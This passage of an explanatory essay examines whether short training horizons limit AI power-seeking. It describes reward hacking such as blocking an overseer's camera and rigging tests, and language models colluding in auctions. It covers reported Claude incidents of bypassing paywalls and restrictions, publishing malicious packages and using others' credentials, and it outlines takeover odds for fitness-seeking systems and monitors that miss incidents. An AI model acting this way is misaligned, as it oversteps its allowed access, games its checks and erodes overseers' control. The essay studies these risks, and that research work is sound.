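The third was a grid in which an agent pushed two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. The episode ended once a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. It would earn 0.9 if it pushed in one box in 10 steps, and 1.7 if it blocked the camera and pushed in both in 30. As the researchers lengthened the agent's horizon, it became more likely to block the camera. The fully short-sighted agent never learned to do so.

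These results are fairly direct evidence that a short training horizon can prevent one kind of power-seeking, in which an agent takes control of its own evaluation. But the researchers designed the settings to reward cheating, and two of the settings had only two steps.

The overseer also has to judge each step without seeing its outcome. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision, then rewarded the summary based on the result. The model again learned to convey nationality through its tone. It was still trained only on the reward for its own step, but that reward now depended on the later decision, just as the departing manager's yearly bonus depended on market share.

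### Why a short training horizon is no guarantee

An agent trained with MONA still has reason to influence whatever determines its current reward. It gains by deceiving the overseer now, though not by preparing to do so next week. In the software task, it could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous within it, which might mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

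Training a model one step at a time can also produce behaviour that spans many steps. Language models learn to predict one word or part of a word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. If developers give a model a lasting character in some other way, it may pursue plans that its reinforcement learning never rewarded. MONA removes one incentive to make such plans but doesn't stop a model from making them for other reasons.

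A longer horizon doesn't always lead to more successful plans. Farquhar and colleagues describe a choice where an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

| | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

The first agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. The second compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower one. Only an agent that sees all three steps is sure to choose well. As in the example from Samiei and colleagues, a slightly longer horizon can be worse than a very short one.

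A short-sighted agent can also gain a long-term advantage by accident. If the first step of a long hack earns enough immediate reward, the agent takes that step for the reward and may later find that it can exploit the result. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning, since few harmful plans bring a reward at every step. That seems right for elaborate deceptions but less so for acquiring money, passwords and computing capacity, which are useful immediately and remain useful later.

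MONA's safety also limits what it can achieve, because an overseer won't approve of a good move that no person can understand. It might never produce anything like the surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The researchers did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still catch and correct most reward hacking.

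### Language models in strategy games

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against standard strategies such as tit for tat. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round, which has the same effect as changing δ. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was disastrous in hostile environments.

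Both companies' models faced the same games, so the contrast suggests that training affects how ruthlessly a model plays, whatever the horizon. It doesn't show that either company's models would seek power outside the games. A model can play ruthlessly because it treats winning as the task.

Other experiments point to short foresight as a cause of harm. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues had groups of language models share resources such as a fishing lake. For example, if a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish and the fish left after each month's catch double, five boats can each take 10 tonnes a month from a full lake indefinitely. If each takes 20, they empty it in the first month. Even the best model kept its resource from running out in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to the models being unable to work out how their actions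 would affect the group in the long run. The models did better when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Models have improved a lot since then, so the failure rate is out of date, but the experiment shows how agents can ruin something they all need without wanting to dominate.

Better foresight may not be enough when each agent serves a different person. An agent that gets more fish for its own user can contribute to the kind of collective self-defeat that Parfit described. A single shared agent could avoid this problem, but whoever controlled it would have power over all the users.

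*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game in which language models ran rival countries. All five models escalated at times. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

A longer horizon can help agents cooperate, though not always to everyone's benefit. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues describe an experiment in which two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had the higher spending limit in exactly half of them. Models that learned from one auction at a time bid up to their limits, as the researchers expected. The researchers expected models that learned from the whole series to take turns winning for a penny. These models tried to collude, sometimes by encoding their limits in the size of their opening bids, but they always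 went back to competing. The researchers blame problems with the training, so we can't infer much from the result about how far-sighted models would behave with better training.

### What Claude did on real websites

Reports from the AI company Anthropic give some idea of how models behave outside games. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude.

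- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that in one case, it obtained a token to query Georgia vote totals that are normally for sale. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes another case, in which a Claude model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic says the cases it has found had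 minimal real-world effects.

Running commands on someone else's server and reaching restricted data are small gains in power. They took Claude little effort and immediately helped with its task, so even an agent with a very short horizon could have reason to make them. The police tip gave Claude no power over anybody and looks more like a careless attempt to complete a form. None of these cases shows that Claude wanted access for its own sake or would have tried to keep it after finishing the task. Anthropic also chose which cases to describe, so we can't use them to estimate how often Claude behaves this way.

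In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of a more serious set of incidents, four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, set out to upload a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency.

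When that failed, the model found a free email service and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. This closely resembles the pattern Omohundro predicted, in which a system seeks resources because they help with an unrelated goal. The goal was narrow, and Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had any goal beyond the assigned exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

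This is useful but inconclusive evidence against a hidden long-term plan. The investigators relied partly on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, but it usually continued when the investigators reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. What a model writes about its beliefs may therefore not reliably explain its actions.

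Claude models have also misbehaved when their instructions did allow internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 test runs by a British government institute, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

A model that acted against its instructions for reasons of its own would be better evidence of power-seeking. Anthropic calls this "agentic misalignment", and its examples include a model that protects another model or steers a human coworker. In earlier tests, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Researchers had set up those scenarios, so the tests show what models can do under pressure but not what they usually try to do.

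### AI systems that want reward soon

Some short-sighted systems may want something other than to complete the task. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term "fitness-seekers" for AI systems that want whatever makes a system do well in training and selection. One might want a high reward in the current episode, while another might want the company to choose it for use. The essay contrasts fitness-seekers with "classic schemers", whose copies all share one long-term goal and pretend to be well-behaved until they can take over.

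Most fitness-seekers should be less dangerous than schemers at first. People can easily give them a high score, so they have less need to take control. Copies of a reward-seeker don't share a goal, and one copy would report another if that earned it a reward. Their misbehaviour is also easier to notice. A schemer can wait for years, but a system that cares only about the current task has to cheat during that task, and it may not mind being caught later. Systems that want to stay in use are an exception, because they have reason to hide their own misbehaviour and sometimes that of other copies.

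Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to become very dangerous if they become far more capable than people. If a system is 99% sure of getting its reward by cooperating, and would get nothing from a failed takeover, then a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 99%. No current system could expect odds that good, but a vastly superhuman one might. It would then have reason to take control to make sure that nobody lowered its score. It would also have to gain control in time to secure the reward it cares about, so a system whose task lasts five minutes has less opportunity than one whose task lasts a year.

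The length of a task isn't always obvious to the system. If developers keep training a system on the results of its work across a whole company, it may come to treat all of that work as a single episode. Its copies would then have a shared interest, and its horizon might grow from minutes to months without anyone deciding to make it more patient.

A system's aims could also change while it works. A very ambitious assignment might lead it to adopt a long-term goal, or it might start to reflect on what it really wants once it realises that nobody is rewarding it any more. A copy with a long-term goal has reason to spread that goal through shared files and messages, unlike a copy that wants only its next reward, which has little reason to spread anything. One copy could be enough to start the spread, so a low chance of producing one on each task is not very reassuring. If that chance were one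 in a million, and a company ran a million tasks a day, the chance of at least one such copy would be 63% on the first day and 99.9% within a week. These numbers are invented, and many such copies might fail to persuade the others.

Someone else can also use fitness-seekers to gain power. A person or a far-sighted AI could promise them a high reward for helping with a coup, and the promise would be believable because it would be so easy to keep. In the coalition model, impatient allies made it easier for the strongest player to break up an alliance. AI systems with narrow horizons could have the same effect without wanting power themselves.

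Fitness-seekers may do damage even if they never help anyone take over. A system that wants to look good to whoever checks its work will neglect what nobody can check. Redwood Research fears that such systems will produce impressive but unreliable research on AI safety, and that people will trust it when they decide whether to build more powerful systems. Its essay presents all this as speculation. The evidence that current systems are fitness-seekers is mostly behaviour, such as rigging tests and playing down problems, that could have other causes.

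### How narrow aims can do lasting harm

An agent may lose interest in its power long before the power disappears. Suppose an agent has to keep a shop's website running through a busy evening. It gives itself administrator rights, opens an account with a second hosting company and copies its files there. The next morning it no longer cares about them, but the rights, the account and the copies still exist. If one task in a thousand left something similar behind and nobody cleaned up, a company that ran 100,000 tasks a day would have 36,500 leftovers after a year. A thief or a more patient AI system could use them to gain far more power than any of the original agents wanted.

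Small gains in power can also add up without anyone trying to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that companies, governments and the media serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Each replacement may look sensible to the person who makes it, because anyone who refuses will fall behind competitors. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies can more easily ignore its citizens. The companies can also use their wealth to influence its laws, so people's loss of economic power also weakens them politically.

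If AI systems took over 5% of the remaining human jobs each year, no single year would look like a seizure of power, but after 20 years people would have about 36% of their original jobs. The short-sighted ones here are mainly the managers and officials who hand over the work. The AI systems may want only to do it well.

Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about how institutions behave and do not measure power already lost. People would start with votes, property and legal rights, and a slow process would give them time to use these. But they would have to recognise the danger and act together, and each step might seem too small to justify the effort. By the time most people wanted to reverse the process, strikes and tax revolts might be much less effective.

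An attempt to gain power can also do harm if it fails. Power-seeking is self-defeating when it serves the agent's own goals badly, regardless of what it does to everyone else. Hitler's bid for an empire failed, but tens of millions of people died in the war he started. An AI system might similarly wreck a power grid or release malicious software before people stopped it, and the software could keep spreading after they shut the system down.

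The threat of shutdown does little to prevent such attempts if the agent cares only about its current task. Low odds of success may not prevent them either if many copies of the agent can each try. Suppose a hundred agents each have an independent 1% chance of seizing control of something important. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and on average 99 of them fail. If each failure does $1 billion in damage, the failures alone do an average of $99 billion in damage, even though they gain the agents nothing.

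### Do early failures warn people?

Short-sighted AI systems tend to reveal that they seek power while they are still weak. A failed attempt to take power gives developers something to study and governments a reason to act. This may be the best reason to hope that short-sighted power-seeking will make the world safer in the long run.

Some evidence suggests that warnings work. After the first incidents in the cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a system that detects when a model tries to break out of a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic found that two newer models behaved this way about 30% of the time. The newer models may have improved for other reasons, and 30% is still a high rate.

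People also have to notice the failure. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 records, missed it, and the company found it only in August. Automatic monitors may not solve this problem. Some of those Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

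Even a failure that everyone notices may lead to the wrong response. Redwood Research warns that people may get used to misbehaviour that worsens gradually, and that developers in a hurry may only train their systems not to do whatever they were caught doing. Such training could favour systems that hide their aims and wait.

For example, suppose 100 models would all misuse power if they could, 90 at the first opportunity and 10 only once they were sure of success. If tests catch 80 of the impatient models and none of the patient ones, 20 dangerous models remain, half of them patient. The developers have removed most of the dangerous models, but any that they release is now five times as likely to be patient. They would do better to find out which part of the training made the models inclined to misuse power, because fixing that could change the patient models as well. Anthropic looked for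 the source of the biased reasoning behind Mythos 5's behaviour and found no single cause.
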